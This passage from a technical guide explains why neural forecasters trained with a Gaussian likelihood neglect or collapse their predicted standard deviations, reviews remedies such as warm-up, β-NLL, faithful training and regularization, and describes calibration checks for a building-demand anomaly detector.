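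As the night forecasts improve further, σ falls there and the night readings get even more weight. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, call this a "rich get richer" effect. They show that NLL training pushes μ in the same direction as squared-error training on readings sampled with probability proportional to 1/σ².

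The demonstration uses a sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. After ten million updates, the network trained on the NLL still hadn't fitted the wave, while squared error gave an optimal fit in about 100,000. The NLL network first learned roughly the best straight line, with σ matching the distance to the wave. Errors above and below the line cancel, so little pushes μ away from it. The network then began to fit the wave from the left, very slowly. Where the forecast is still a flat line through the wave, σ is about 0.28, or 28 times the true noise. A reading there therefore has about 1/800 of the weight of a reading in a fitted stretch. The failure persisted across most network sizes and learning rates, although larger networks did somewhat better.

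Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023) reproduced the result in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* and offered a second explanation, which is that the NLL can have several local minima. In their example, half of the data come from a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the other half from one with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1. The model has a separate σ for each half but only one μ for both. The loss has a minimum near μ = 2, where σ is small for the first half and large for the second, and another near μ = 5, where σ is large for the first half and small for the second. The minimum near 5 is lower by about 0.8 per reading, but gradient descent that starts near 2 stays there.

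### Collapse of σ on the training data

The standard deviation σ collapses when the network has enough capacity to memorize its training readings, including their noise. Training shrinks σ whenever the training residuals are smaller than σ, so as the residuals approach zero, σ does too.

Suppose the forecaster has memorized past afternoons to within about 1 kW, and its σ has shrunk to match. The average training loss at 2 p.m. is then ln 1 + ½ = 0.5, which looks much better than the 3.5 of a forecaster with the correct σ of 20 kW. But the noise on new afternoons is still 20 kW. Even with a perfect μ, the average loss there is ln 1 + 20²/2 = 200, and a three-sigma limit of 3 kW flags 88% of normal afternoons.

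*Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) shows that the unpenalized NLL has no minimum for an infinitely flexible model. If μ matches even one reading exactly, the loss can fall towards minus infinity. Making μ smoother doesn't rule this out, because even a very smooth curve may pass exactly through a training point.

### Telling the two failures apart

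The clearest comparison is with the same network trained on squared error alone, with no σ output. A builder should train this version first and record its root mean squared error (RMSE) on held-out data.

| | Neglect | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Training NLL | levels off early, or falls very slowly | keeps falling |
| Held-out NLL | stays near the training NLL | turns upward while the training NLL falls |
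| Held-out RMSE | well above the point-only network's | often close to the point-only network's |
| Held-out residuals | average far from zero at some hours | average near zero |
| Standard deviation of held-out z-scores | about 1 | far above 1 |
| Effect on the detector | misses anomalies | flags many normal readings |

Neglect is harder to notice because σ matches the residuals. The forecaster that predicts 400 kW for 2 p.m. with a σ of 102 kW would pass a check of the z-scores alone. But its three-sigma band runs from 94 to 706 kW, so a reading of 700 kW, ten true standard deviations above the true mean, raises no alarm. The error is visible in the residuals at 2 p.m., which average +100 kW.

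A histogram of held-out residuals can also help. Seitzer and colleagues plotted one for a model that predicts how an object slides when pushed. After training with the NLL, the histogram had several peaks and a long tail, because the network fitted the easy cases very accurately and largely failed to fit a group of hard ones. After training with squared error, it had a single peak. The hard cases were the most important ones, in which there was a physical interaction to predict. For a building, the equivalent would be the first hot afternoons of the year or the mornings after a holiday.

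### Three phases with swapped halves

Nix and Weigend warned about both failures when they introduced the method in 1994, and their training procedure deals with both.

1. Split the data at random into halves A and B. Train μ on A with squared error, which amounts to holding σ constant, and stop when the error on B is lowest.
2. Freeze μ. Add a layer of hidden units for σ that receives both the inputs and the hidden units behind μ. Train it on B to predict the squared residuals, and use A to decide when to stop. Start σ² at the mean squared error on B.
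3. Split the data again into new halves, unfreeze everything, and train all weights on one half with the full NLL. Stop when the NLL on the other half is lowest.

Training μ alone first prevents neglect, because every residual has the same weight until μ is reasonable. Swapping the halves in the second phase protects against collapse, because a network that has overfitted A has residuals that are too small on A but not on B.

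They first tested this by training on 1,000 synthetic points with known, input-dependent noise and evaluating on 100,000 new ones. The squared error, as a share of the total variance, was 0.593 after the first phase and 0.570 after the third, compared with 0.563 for the true function. Of the new observations, 67.0% fell within one σ and 94.6% within two, close to the 68.3% and 95.4% expected for a Gaussian.

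The second test, on measurements of a laser's intensity, went less well. Squared error on new data again fell, from 0.0156 to 0.0139 of the total variance, but only 63.1% of observations lay within one σ and 88.0% within two. A two-sigma rule would have flagged 12% of normal readings instead of the 4.6% expected from Gaussian errors. The problem didn't show in the training data, where coverage was 69.4% and 94.9%, close to the Gaussian values. If the errors were Gaussian, σ would have to be 11% larger to restore the one-sigma figure and 29% larger to restore the two-sigma figure, so multiplying σ by a constant can't correct both figures. Nix and Weigend knew that the laser errors weren't Gaussian.

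One drawback of the procedure is that each phase trains on only half of the data. A random split also suits hourly data poorly. The hours just before and after a held-out reading are probably in the training half, so residuals on the held-out half will tend to be smaller than those on future weeks. Holding out whole weeks avoids most of this problem.

### Warming up on μ

The warm-up is the simplest part of the procedure to keep. It trains μ with a constant σ before both outputs are trained together. In the example with two local minima, the warm-up minimizes squared error and gives μ = 3.5, the mean of all the data. The NLL decreases from there towards μ = 5, so gradient descent finds the better minimum.

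Sluijterman and colleagues found that a warm-up let the network fit the sine wave. They also compared training schemes on seven small regression data sets, choosing the settings by cross-validation. The RMSE fell most on Energy, from 2.20 to 0.85, and on Yacht, from 8.87 to 1.00. It changed little on others, such as Boston Housing, where it was 3.56 without a warm-up and 3.84 with one, a difference smaller than the standard errors.

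They found no consistent difference between freezing μ after the warm-up and continuing to train both outputs. They recommend starting σ at about the same value for every input, so that the random starting point doesn't give some regions less weight. They also recommend clipping gradients, which means capping their size at each update. Clipping matters because a small σ makes the gradient for μ very large. For example, a 1 kW residual with a σ of 0.1 kW gives a gradient of 100.

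### Reducing the weight: β-NLL

A warm-up only postpones the 1/σ² weighting. Seitzer and colleagues change the weighting itself with a loss they call β-NLL:

L = ⌊σ²ᵝ⌋ · (ln σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)).

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mark a stop-gradient, so training uses the value of σ²ᵝ but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for μ becomes −(y − μ)·σ²ᵝ/σ². With β = 0, this is the ordinary NLL gradient. With β = 1, σ² cancels and μ gets the same gradient as under squared error. With β = 0.5, each residual has weight 1/σ.

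The table applies this to the half-trained forecaster, whose forecast is 1 kW off at 3 a.m. and 100 kW off at 2 p.m.

| β | Weight on a residual | Gradient at 3 a.m. | Gradient at 2 p.m. | Ratio, 2 p.m. to 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/σ² | 0.038 | 0.0096 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1/σ | 0.20 | 0.98 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

For any fixed input, the best μ and σ are the same as under the NLL, because the factor σ²ᵝ only rescales the gradients. The gradient for ln σ becomes σ²ᵝ(1 − z²), so when the network learns σ with β = 1, an afternoon reading with a σ of 20 kW counts 16 times as much as a night reading with a σ of 5 kW. With β = 0.5, it counts four times as much. A large β therefore protects μ but may make σ less accurate in the quiet hours.

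The results for the sliding object are consistent with this. The RMSE was 0.0192 with the NLL, 0.0064 with β = 0.5 and 0.0074 with β = 1. Squared error alone gave 0.0068, so β = 0.5 recovered all the accuracy that the NLL had lost. The average log-likelihood, which is higher when μ and σ fit the data better, was 7.97 for the NLL, 9.28 for β = 0.5 and 6.58 for β = 1. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5. The modified Gaussian loss that Cataldo used on electricity prices is β-NLL with β = 0.5.

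On 12 small benchmark data sets, however, β-NLL did not fully match squared error. Squared error had the best RMSE, or one statistically indistinguishable from the best, on all 12, compared with seven for β-NLL with β = 0.5 and five for the NLL.

The β-NLL can't be used to rank models, because its weighting factor changes with σ, so it is better to monitor the ordinary NLL and the RMSE. Unlike the ordinary NLL, the β-NLL also depends on the units. If it is computed in kilowatts, a factory that uses a hundred times as much power as an office has a hundred times as much influence with β = 0.5 and ten thousand times as much with β = 1. Computing the loss in scaled units, before converting back to kilowatts, avoids this.

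### Removing σ's influence on μ altogether

Even with β = 1, σ can still affect μ through layers that the two outputs share. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, close this route as well. They call a model faithful if adding a σ output doesn't make its point forecasts worse than those of the point-only network, and they achieve this with two changes. They multiply the gradient for μ by σ², which cancels the weighting, and they stop the gradient for σ before it reaches the shared layers. One can get the same effect with the loss

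½(y − μ)² + ln σ + (y − ⌊μ⌋)²/(2σ²),

where σ treats the output of the shared layers as a constant. Each update to μ and to the shared layers is then identical to an update under squared error. Given the same starting weights and the same order of data, the point forecasts are exactly those of the point-only network.

Stirn and colleagues tested this on 11 benchmark data sets. The ordinary NLL had the best or tied for best RMSE on one, β-NLL with β = 0.5 on seven, and faithful training on all 11. The gaps were sometimes large. On the Naval data set, with the target scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the RMSE was 0.533 with the NLL, 0.159 with β = 0.5 and 0.025 with faithful training.

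Faithful training cannot, by construction, produce a better μ than the point-only network, as Stirn and colleagues acknowledge, so it gives up any benefit from weighting noisy readings less. It also restricts σ to features that the shared layers learned for μ. For example, broken cloud might make afternoon cooling more erratic without changing its average, and training the shared layers only to forecast the average would not train them to detect that cloud.

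### Regularization against collapse

β-NLL and faithful training deal with neglect, but neither stops σ from shrinking along with the training residuals. One remedy is regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the network's weights that favours smoother functions. Most implementations apply the same penalty to the whole network. Sluijterman and colleagues argue that μ and σ need different ones, because the best penalty depends on how smooth the true function is. Demand may rise steeply at 7 a.m. and depend on weather and weekday, while its noise changes more gradually.

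In the benchmarks, the best penalty for σ was either about the same as the penalty for μ or ten times as large. Separate penalties without a warm-up cut the RMSE on Energy from 2.20 to 0.47, better than a warm-up alone. On Yacht they cut it from 8.87 to 3.31, and adding the warm-up brought it to 0.92. A stronger penalty on σ also helps keep the model from neglecting a badly fitted stretch, because a smooth σ can't rise steeply around that stretch. Separate penalties require σ to have some layers of its own.

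Wong-Toi and colleagues mapped what happens for every combination of the two penalties. Their loss is

ρ · NLL + (1 − ρ) · [γ‖θ‖² + (1 − γ)‖φ‖²],

where θ holds the weights of the network for μ and φ those of a separate network for σ (strictly, for 1/σ²). The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the data count compared with the penalties, and γ sets the share of the penalty that falls on μ. The resulting map, which they call a phase diagram, has five regions.

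| Penalties | μ | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong on both | flat | constant |
| Strong on μ | flat | follows the residuals around the flat line |
| Weak on μ | passes through the training readings | close to zero |
| Moderate on μ, very weak on σ | reasonable | matches each training residual |
| Balanced | follows the signal | follows the noise |

The second row is an extreme form of neglect and the third is collapse. Where the penalties are weak, the boundary between them is sharp, so a small change in one setting can turn a flat forecast into a memorized one. The map had a similar shape on simulated data, on four benchmark data sets and in a theoretical model that doesn't involve neural networks.

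They found that the line ρ = 1 − γ crosses the balanced region, so a search over 20 values along it requires training 20 networks instead of the 400 in a full grid. On this line, relative to the NLL, the penalty on σ is γ and the penalty on μ is γ²/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.1 these are 0.1 and 0.011, a ratio of nine, which is close to the factor of ten that Sluijterman and colleagues reached by a different method.

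The search by Wong-Toi and colleagues scores σ by its squared difference from the absolute residual. For Gaussian errors, the average absolute residual is 0.80 times the true σ, so this criterion favours a σ that is 20% too small. Held-out NLL is a better criterion for a detector.

They also compared their search with β-NLL. The mean squared error of μ was 0.11 with their method and 15 with β-NLL on a concrete-strength data set, and 0.01 against 340 on Yacht. On Power, β-NLL did slightly better, with 0.03 against 0.04. The targets had a variance of 1, so a constant forecast would score about 1, and errors of 15 and 340 mean that some of the β-NLL runs went badly wrong. These results are a reason not to rely on β-NLL without regularization, but they may be little evidence of how it performs when well tuned.

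### Fitting σ afterwards on held-out data

The other remedy for collapse is to fit σ only to residuals on readings not used to train μ. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, do this by simplifying Nix and Weigend's second phase and leaving out the third. They train an ordinary network on squared error, freeze it, and record each layer's outputs on the held-out data. For each layer, they fit a small model that predicts σ² as a softplus of a weighted sum of that layer's outputs. They then average the resulting Gaussians. These share the same μ, so the combined variance is the average of the σ² values.

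The method uses the intermediate layers because the last layer may have lost information that matters only for the noise, the weakness of faithful training described above. In the paper's tests, intermediate layers usually gave a better σ than the last layer. A more flexible model for σ did worse than the weighted sum unless its regularization was tuned carefully.

They compared this with joint training on molecules, photographs of faces and two data tables. For a fair comparison, they multiplied each jointly trained network's σ by a single correction factor fitted on the same held-out data. Fitting σ afterwards gave the best held-out NLL on nine of ten molecular properties. On one of these, an energy, it scored −3.45, against −2.99 for the best jointly trained network. On California house prices β-NLL was better, at 0.434 against 0.519. Fitting σ afterwards needs few held-out readings. On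 one molecular property, 200 readings, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, were enough to beat the jointly trained networks.

The approach doesn't change μ, so it also works on a large pretrained model that would be too expensive to retrain. Jordahn and colleagues applied it to two such models from chemistry but tested no time series. A builder could use it on a time-series foundation model with accessible internal layers, but that would be an extrapolation from their results.

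### How common is neglect?

Jordahn and colleagues also dispute part of the earlier diagnosis. They saw collapse everywhere, and the jointly trained networks had extremely poor held-out NLL without the correction factor. But they mostly did not see neglect, as five ways of training σ jointly or as a constant gave similar point forecasts on most tasks. For age estimation from photographs, the average error was 4.88 years with a constant σ, 4.86 with the ordinary NLL and 4.87 with β-NLL. The shrunken σ values were often still larger where the errors were larger, and the single correction factor was enough to make them useful.

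Jordahn and colleagues' explanation is that earlier studies may have stopped training too soon. When σ collapses, the held-out NLL starts to rise, perhaps long before μ has finished improving. Stopping at the lowest held-out NLL then gives a poor μ, which researchers may blame on the optimization. Jordahn and colleagues instead stopped when the held-out error of μ was lowest.

This probably explains some of the reported failures, but it can't explain the sine wave, where the RMSE was still poor after ten million updates. It also doesn't fit the results of Sluijterman and colleagues, who trained for a fixed 1,000 passes through the data in each stage and still found that the error on Energy was more than four times as large without a warm-up or separate penalties.

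Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) give newer evidence in *A Tale of Two Variances* that the ordinary NLL is unreliable. They trained networks 50 times at each of nine training-set sizes, from 10 to 2,000 readings, and measured how much the CRPS on test data varied between runs. For networks that learn σ with the NLL, this variation peaked sharply at intermediate sizes on several data sets instead of shrinking steadily as the training set grew. On bike-sharing demand in Seoul with 100 training readings, a single run's CRPS typically differed from the average of all runs by 94%, and only 6% of runs came within 10% of that average.

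Replacing the NLL with β-NLL restored regular behaviour on all three data sets for which the change is reported. Regularity here means how well a smooth power law fits the decline in variation, where an R² of 1 is a perfect fit. R² rose from 0.158 to 0.950 on robot-arm data, from 0.825 to 0.989 on power consumption data from Tetouan, Morocco, and from 0.530 to 0.976 on the Seoul data. Training for 2,000 passes instead of 500 raised R² on the robot-arm data only to 0.511, which counts against the idea that the networks simply needed longer training.

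The study tested only networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The CRPS mixes errors in μ with errors in σ, so the peaks may come partly from collapse. A high R² shows only that a method's results vary predictably, and those results can still be mediocre.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, argue that neglect is worst for rare cases, since these tend to have large residuals. They train μ on squared error with extra weight for readings that are rare or have a large σ, and use a stop-gradient to keep the training of μ and σ separate. On the rarest ages in a collection of face photographs, this reduced the average error from 13.4 years with plain squared error to 10.8. But plain squared error doesn't suffer from neglect, and the extra weight for rarity could explain the gain. Their case against the NLL therefore rests mainly on their argument about its gradients.

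Network size and data set size probably explain much of the disagreement. Jordahn and colleagues used large modern networks, mostly with between 19,000 and 370,000 training examples. A large enough network eventually fits every training reading, including the ones it neglected at first, and the risk then becomes collapse instead. The sine wave and Seoul results come from small networks or small data sets. A forecaster for one building, with 8,760 hourly readings a year, is closer to the small end, so both failures are possible.

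### Whether learning σ improves μ

In theory, weighting residuals by 1/σ² should improve the forecast, provided σ is right. Suppose a change in the building shifts demand by the same amount at all hours, and we estimate the shift from one reading at 3 a.m., where σ is 5 kW, and one at 2 p.m., where σ is 20 kW. The plain average of the two residuals has a standard error of √(5² + 20²)/2 ≈ 10.3 kW. Weighting each residual by 1/σ² reduces the standard error to 4.9 kW.

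Nix and Weigend reported gains, as did Cataldo, but Stirn and colleagues found that the ordinary NLL usually made μ worse. Cataldo suggests that both results can hold because the volatility of electricity prices changes over time, so there is variation in σ for the model to learn. This is plausible but untested. More than half of Cataldo's largest gain, the graph network's, came from the German market alone. None of Cataldo's gains is evidence for the ordinary Gaussian NLL, since Cataldo didn't train with it.

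Jordahn and colleagues found little difference in most cases. On one molecular property, however, joint training with β-NLL gave an average error of 0.043, compared with 0.077 for the network with a constant σ, though the constant-σ error varied a lot between runs. Learning σ may slightly improve μ on data whose noise clearly varies.

### A default recipe

For one building with about a year of hourly data and a small or medium-sized network, the evidence supports the following procedure.

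1. Set aside two groups of whole weeks spread over the year, for example eight weeks for deciding when to stop and eight for fitting σ.
2. Train the network on squared error alone, stop when the RMSE on the first group is lowest, and record that RMSE.
3. Add a σ output with a small hidden layer of its own. Start it at the recorded RMSE for every input.
4. Train both outputs with β-NLL at β = 0.5 in scaled units, with clipped gradients and a penalty on σ's own weights ten times that on the rest.
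5. Stop when the RMSE on the first group is lowest, and track the ordinary NLL alongside it.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with about five random seeds. Keep the joint model only if its RMSE is no worse than the point-only network's, allowing for the spread between seeds.
7. Correct σ on the second group of weeks, which neither μ nor the stopping rule has used.

If the joint model fails the comparison in step 6, it is safer to return to the point-only network and fit σ to its residuals on the second group. Fitting σ to residuals is also the safer choice for a pretrained model that can't be retrained. Faithful training is an alternative when there is too little data to set aside a group for fitting σ, but it still needs some held-out readings for the correction.

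With a much larger network trained on many buildings, the ordinary NLL may do just as well if you stop training based on the RMSE and correct σ afterwards. If the hours that matter most are rare and hard to forecast, such as heatwave afternoons, a β nearer to 1 gives them more weight, but σ at quiet hours then needs a closer check. With only a few weeks of data, results from a single run can be far from typical, and a network that makes only point forecasts, with one σ overall or one for each block of similar hours, is the better choice.

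## Checking and correcting the standard deviations

The trained model predicts a σ for every hour, but training doesn't guarantee that σ matches the spread of the residuals on new data. The right correction depends on the kind of error in σ, so a builder should identify that before changing anything. The checks below use z-scores from normal operation, so the builder has to remove known faults from the data first.

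The check also needs readings that the forecaster was not trained on. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, describe the extreme case of a model that passes exactly through its training points. Its intervals contain all of those points, whatever their stated probability, so their coverage there doesn't show whether the standard deviations are right.

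### Checks on all readings together

The mean z-score should be near 0. If it is 0.3, demand runs 0.3σ above the forecast on average, which calls for correcting μ rather than widening σ. If the errors are independent, the mean of N z-scores has a standard error of 1/√N, or 0.027 for the 1,344 hours in eight weeks. Errors in nearby hours are often correlated, which makes the real uncertainty larger here and in the other checks.

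The mean of z² should be near 1, with a standard error of √(2/N), or 0.039 for eight weeks. A mean above 1 can come from a biased μ as well as from a σ that is too small.

Comparing the average squared residual with the average σ² is a weaker test, because it ignores which σ belongs to which residual. Pernot (2023), in *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, randomly shuffled correct σ values among 5,000 synthetic readings. The ratio of the two averages was still 0.98, but the variance of z was 53.8. Pernot also notes that if a forecaster computes μ and σ from n random Gaussian draws, the variance of z should be (n − 1)/(n − 3) instead of 1, which is 2 for five draws and 1.02 for a hundred.

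One bad reading can substantially raise the mean of z². The faulty 1,000 kW reading at 2 p.m., with z = 25, adds 625/1,344 ≈ 0.47 to an eight-week mean but hardly changes the median. Half of all Gaussian z-scores lie within 0.6745 of zero, so the median of z² should be about 0.455. If the mean is high and the median is near 0.455, a few extreme readings are raising the mean. If both are too high by the same factor, σ is too small.

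Coverage at 1, 2 and 3σ adds information about the shape of the errors. The table gives the expected coverage for a correct σ and for four kinds of fault.

| | Mean z² | Median z² | Within 1σ | Within 2σ | Within 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 0.455 | 68.3% | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| σ 20% too small | 1.56 | 0.71 | 57.6% | 89.0% | 98.4% |
| σ 25% too large | 0.64 | 0.29 | 78.9% | 98.8% | 99.98% |
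| μ too low by 0.5σ | 1.25 | 0.58 | 62.5% | 92.7% | 99.4% |
| σ correct, Laplace errors | 1.00 | 0.24 | 75.7% | 94.1% | 98.6% |

In the last row, too many readings lie within 1σ and too few within 3σ. No single change to σ can correct both.

#### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) of a reading is the probability the forecaster gave to values up to that reading. For a Gaussian it is u = Φ(z), so the 212 kW reading at 3 a.m., with z = 2.4, has u = 0.992. If the predictive distributions are right, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so each bin of a histogram with ten equal bins holds about 10% of the readings. *Evaluating Density Forecasts* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1997) brought this check to economic forecasting.

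A ∪-shaped histogram usually means σ is too small. If σ is 20% too small, each outer bin holds 15% of the readings and each of the two middle bins holds 8%. A ∩ shape usually means σ is too large. A slope means μ is biased. If the forecast is too low by 0.5σ, the top bin holds 22% of the readings and the bottom bin holds 4%.

These interpretations of the shapes can be wrong. Suppose σ is right for the noise, but the forecast is 20 kW too low on Monday afternoons and 20 kW too high on Friday afternoons. The histogram for those afternoons is ∪-shaped, with 20% of readings in each outer bin, because μ is wrong. Laplace errors with a correct σ produce a ∩ shape, with 15% in each middle bin and 8% in each outer one. Shrinking σ in response would flag even more normal readings, and 1.4% of them are already beyond 3σ, about five times the Gaussian share. With ten bins, every reading beyond 1.28σ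 on one side falls in the same bin, so the histogram doesn't directly show the region beyond 3σ that a three-sigma rule uses.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) point out in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that a correct forecast gives a flat histogram, but an incorrect forecast can give one too. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* warns that the rank histogram, the version weather forecasters use, can also be flat when the forecasts are unreliable.

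The number of bins also matters when there are few readings, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020). Eight weeks contain only 56 readings for 2 p.m. Ten bins would hold an average of 5.6 readings each, and the count in each bin would have a standard deviation of 2.2, so four bins are a better choice.

### How much data a tail check needs

If the forecast errors are Gaussian and σ is correct, about 27 of 10,000 readings fall more than 3σ from the forecast. This count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 5, so a count from 17 to 38 is consistent with a correct σ. Ten thousand hourly readings take 14 months to collect. In eight weeks the expected count is 3.6, which is too few to distinguish the intended false alarm rate from twice that rate.

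The relative error of an observed exceedance rate is about one over the square root of the number of exceedances. Estimating the 3σ rate to within 20% therefore takes 25 exceedances, or about 9,300 readings. Estimating it to within 10% takes about 37,000 readings, which is more than four years of hourly data.

Finding no exceedances is also weak evidence. If the true rate is p, the chance that none of 10,000 readings exceeds the limit is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% at p = 0.03%. So 14 months without an exceedance only bounds the rate below about 0.03% at 95% confidence, or 2.6 false alarms a year. That isn't enough to confirm the Gaussian rate beyond 4σ, which is 0.006%, almost five times lower.

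Splitting by hour leaves even fewer readings beyond 3σ. Of 10,000 hourly readings, about 417 fall at 3 a.m., and roughly one should exceed 3σ. The rate beyond 3σ for a single hour is therefore nearly always extrapolated from the middle of the distribution. A few undetected faults in the "normal" data can also double the count of readings beyond 3σ.

### Checks by hour, by size of σ and by horizon

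The share of values within one predicted σ can average the correct 68% even when the predictions are far off at particular hours. This happens, for example, if the true σ is 5 kW at 3 a.m. and 20 kW at 2 p.m., but the forecaster predicts 10 kW and 10.8 kW.

| | 3 a.m. | 2 p.m. | Both hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| True σ | 5 kW | 20 kW | |
| Predicted σ | 10 kW | 10.8 kW | |
| Within 1σ | 95.4% | 41.1% | 68.3% |
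| Mean z² | 0.25 | 3.43 | 1.84 |
| σ after multiplying by √1.84 | 13.6 kW | 14.6 kW | |
| Mean z² after multiplying | 0.14 | 1.86 | 1.00 |

Coverage within 1σ is exactly right on average. The mean of z² is 1.84 instead of 1.00, which shows that something is wrong, but multiplying every σ by √1.84 ≈ 1.36 corrects the mean and still leaves the detector no better than one with a single pooled σ. The error can be found only by checking the standard deviations separately for each hour.

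The same problem arises however the readings are grouped. Pernot distinguishes two ways to group them. Grouping by the size of σ tests whether readings with a predicted σ near 5 kW or 20 kW have errors of that size. Grouping by an input, such as hour or temperature, tests whether σ is right under each condition.

A forecaster can pass a check that groups forecasts by σ and fail one that groups them by weekday. Suppose it gives σ = 20 kW for both Monday and Friday afternoons, while the true values are 24 and 15 kW. The group with σ = 20 passes because the root mean square of the true values is √((24² + 15²)/2) ≈ 20 kW, but grouping by weekday shows the error. A forecaster that gives every hour the same σ passes any grouping by σ if that value is right on average, because there is only one group. In one of Pernot's synthetic cases, nearly constant σ values replaced the correct ones. The variance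 of z was still 1.02, and only the grouped checks could show that the σ values were wrong.

The mean of z² is noisy in small groups. With 56 readings, it falls between about 0.66 and 1.40 in 95% of cases even if σ is exactly right, so one or two of the 24 hours will look wrong by chance. Six blocks of four hours, with 224 readings each, are a better starting point unless neighbouring hours differ a great deal.

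Forecasts for several hours ahead also need a check at each horizon. *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that the size and bias of residuals differ substantially between horizons, particularly after the series has changed. If the forecaster always runs at midnight, checking by horizon is the same as checking by hour of day, since the fourteenth hour ahead is always 2 p.m., but if it runs every hour, the two checks are separate.

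Errors in σ can also cancel over time, as when σ is too small one month and too large the next. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) measures such errors by computing coverage in a moving window and averaging the squared difference from the target. Chance alone gives 1σ coverage in a one-week window a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points.

#### Evidence that averages hide errors

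*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 pretrained models, without retraining, on 55 data sets from the GIFT-Eval benchmark. For each of nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9, it compared the stated probability with the share of readings below the predicted quantile, then averaged the absolute differences. It did this for all forecast steps pooled, for each step separately, and for each step among forecasts with similar predicted values.

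| Model | All steps pooled | Each step | Each step, by predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 5.0 points | 8.0 points | 11.6 points |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 points | 9.2 points | 12.3 points |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 points | 10.1 points | 12.5 points |
| Sundial | 14.7 points | 16.8 points | 19.6 points |

Across all 14 models, the error for separate steps was on average 40% larger than the pooled error. The gap was most striking for Moirai-Small on hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, where the pooled error was only 0.8 percentage points but coverage was off by up to 38 points at some hours of the day. On hourly air pollution data, 27% of readings fell below the model's 10% quantile when it predicted pollution peaks, but the opposite error for low predictions cancelled this on average.

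Part of the increase from left to right in the table is noise, because smaller groups always show some spurious error. The study estimated the noise by shuffling the coverage records among the predicted values. Noise accounted for 4.3 of the 6.3 points added by grouping on the predicted value in data sets with fewer than 50 forecast windows, and for 1.1 of the 3.5 points in those with at least 1,000.

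A perfect forecast looks badly calibrated wherever a series always takes the same value. Solar output at night is always zero, so a perfect forecast has all its quantiles at zero, and every reading counts as at or below every quantile. It is better to leave such hours out of the calibration check.

### Sharpness

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose a forecaster ignores the weather and the weekday and always outputs the yearly average for 2 p.m., 500 kW, with σ = 60 kW. If demand at that hour varies over the year in a roughly Gaussian way with a standard deviation of 60 kW, this forecaster is well calibrated. A second forecaster that uses the weather and the weekday to reduce its errors, and correctly outputs σ = 20 kW, is also well calibrated. But the limits of a three-sigma rule are ±180 kW for the first forecaster and ±60 kW for the second, so a fault that adds 100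 kW will usually cross only the second forecaster's limits.

Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, and the average σ is a simple measure of it. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues proposed the usual principle of preferring the sharpest calibrated forecast. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) adds that two calibrated forecasts can differ in sharpness only because they use different information, as a long-run climate average and a weather model do. Rescaling σ therefore can't turn the 60 kW forecaster into the 20 kW one, which would take better inputs or a better model.

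The NLL and the CRPS reward calibration and sharpness together, so they are good for choosing between forecasters but don't show whether σ is right. In forecasts of blood glucose readings, Adler and colleagues found that a score closely related to the CRPS followed the accuracy of the point forecasts. It ranked an ARIMA model as the best calibrated, but a direct comparison of stated and observed frequencies did not.

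### Accuracy without calibration in foundation models

A forecaster can also be accurate and sharp but wrong about its own errors. In September 2026, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, tested six pretrained models without retraining: Chronos-2, TiRex, Moirai 2.0, Sundial, TimesFM and Toto. They used three series:

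- vehicle counts at a Romanian road junction, one per second for two hours
- the hourly electricity load of Poland's national grid over 17 months
- daily prices of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

The 10% and 90% quantiles from each model formed an 80% interval. The interval coverage error is the absolute difference between the share of readings outside the interval and the intended 0.20, so zero is perfect.

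At the longest traffic horizon, 1,800 seconds, TimesFM had a coverage error of 0.73, so an interval meant to hold 80% of readings must have held 7%. Moirai 2.0 had an error of 0.56, so its interval held 24%. Toto's error was only 0.07, and Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed below 0.06 at every horizon.

These figures come from only two test segments. Each segment at that horizon needs 4,500 seconds of data, and successive segments start 1,800 seconds apart, so a third doesn't fit into the 7,478-second series. The result shows that σ can collapse over long forecasts, but two segments are too few to rank the models reliably. Michael and colleagues suggest that Toto did well because it outputs a mixture of Student-t distributions. Toto 2.0 dropped that output layer, so Toto's result may not apply to it.

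The Polish load series is closer to a building's demand. At 12 hours ahead, Chronos-2, TiRex and Sundial were almost equally accurate, with average percentage errors between 3.92% and 3.95%, compared with 14% for ARIMA. But at 24 hours ahead, Sundial's coverage error was about 0.45 however much history it received, so its 80% interval contained only about 35% of readings. TiRex's coverage error stayed between 0.01 and 0.04. In the larger 2026 study of 14 models, Sundial's 80% interval also covered too few outcomes, at 40%.

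Michael and colleagues found that Chronos-2 was among the best models on both accuracy and calibration. Although they describe a trade-off between the two, this result suggests that accuracy and calibration are separate properties and that a builder has to check both.

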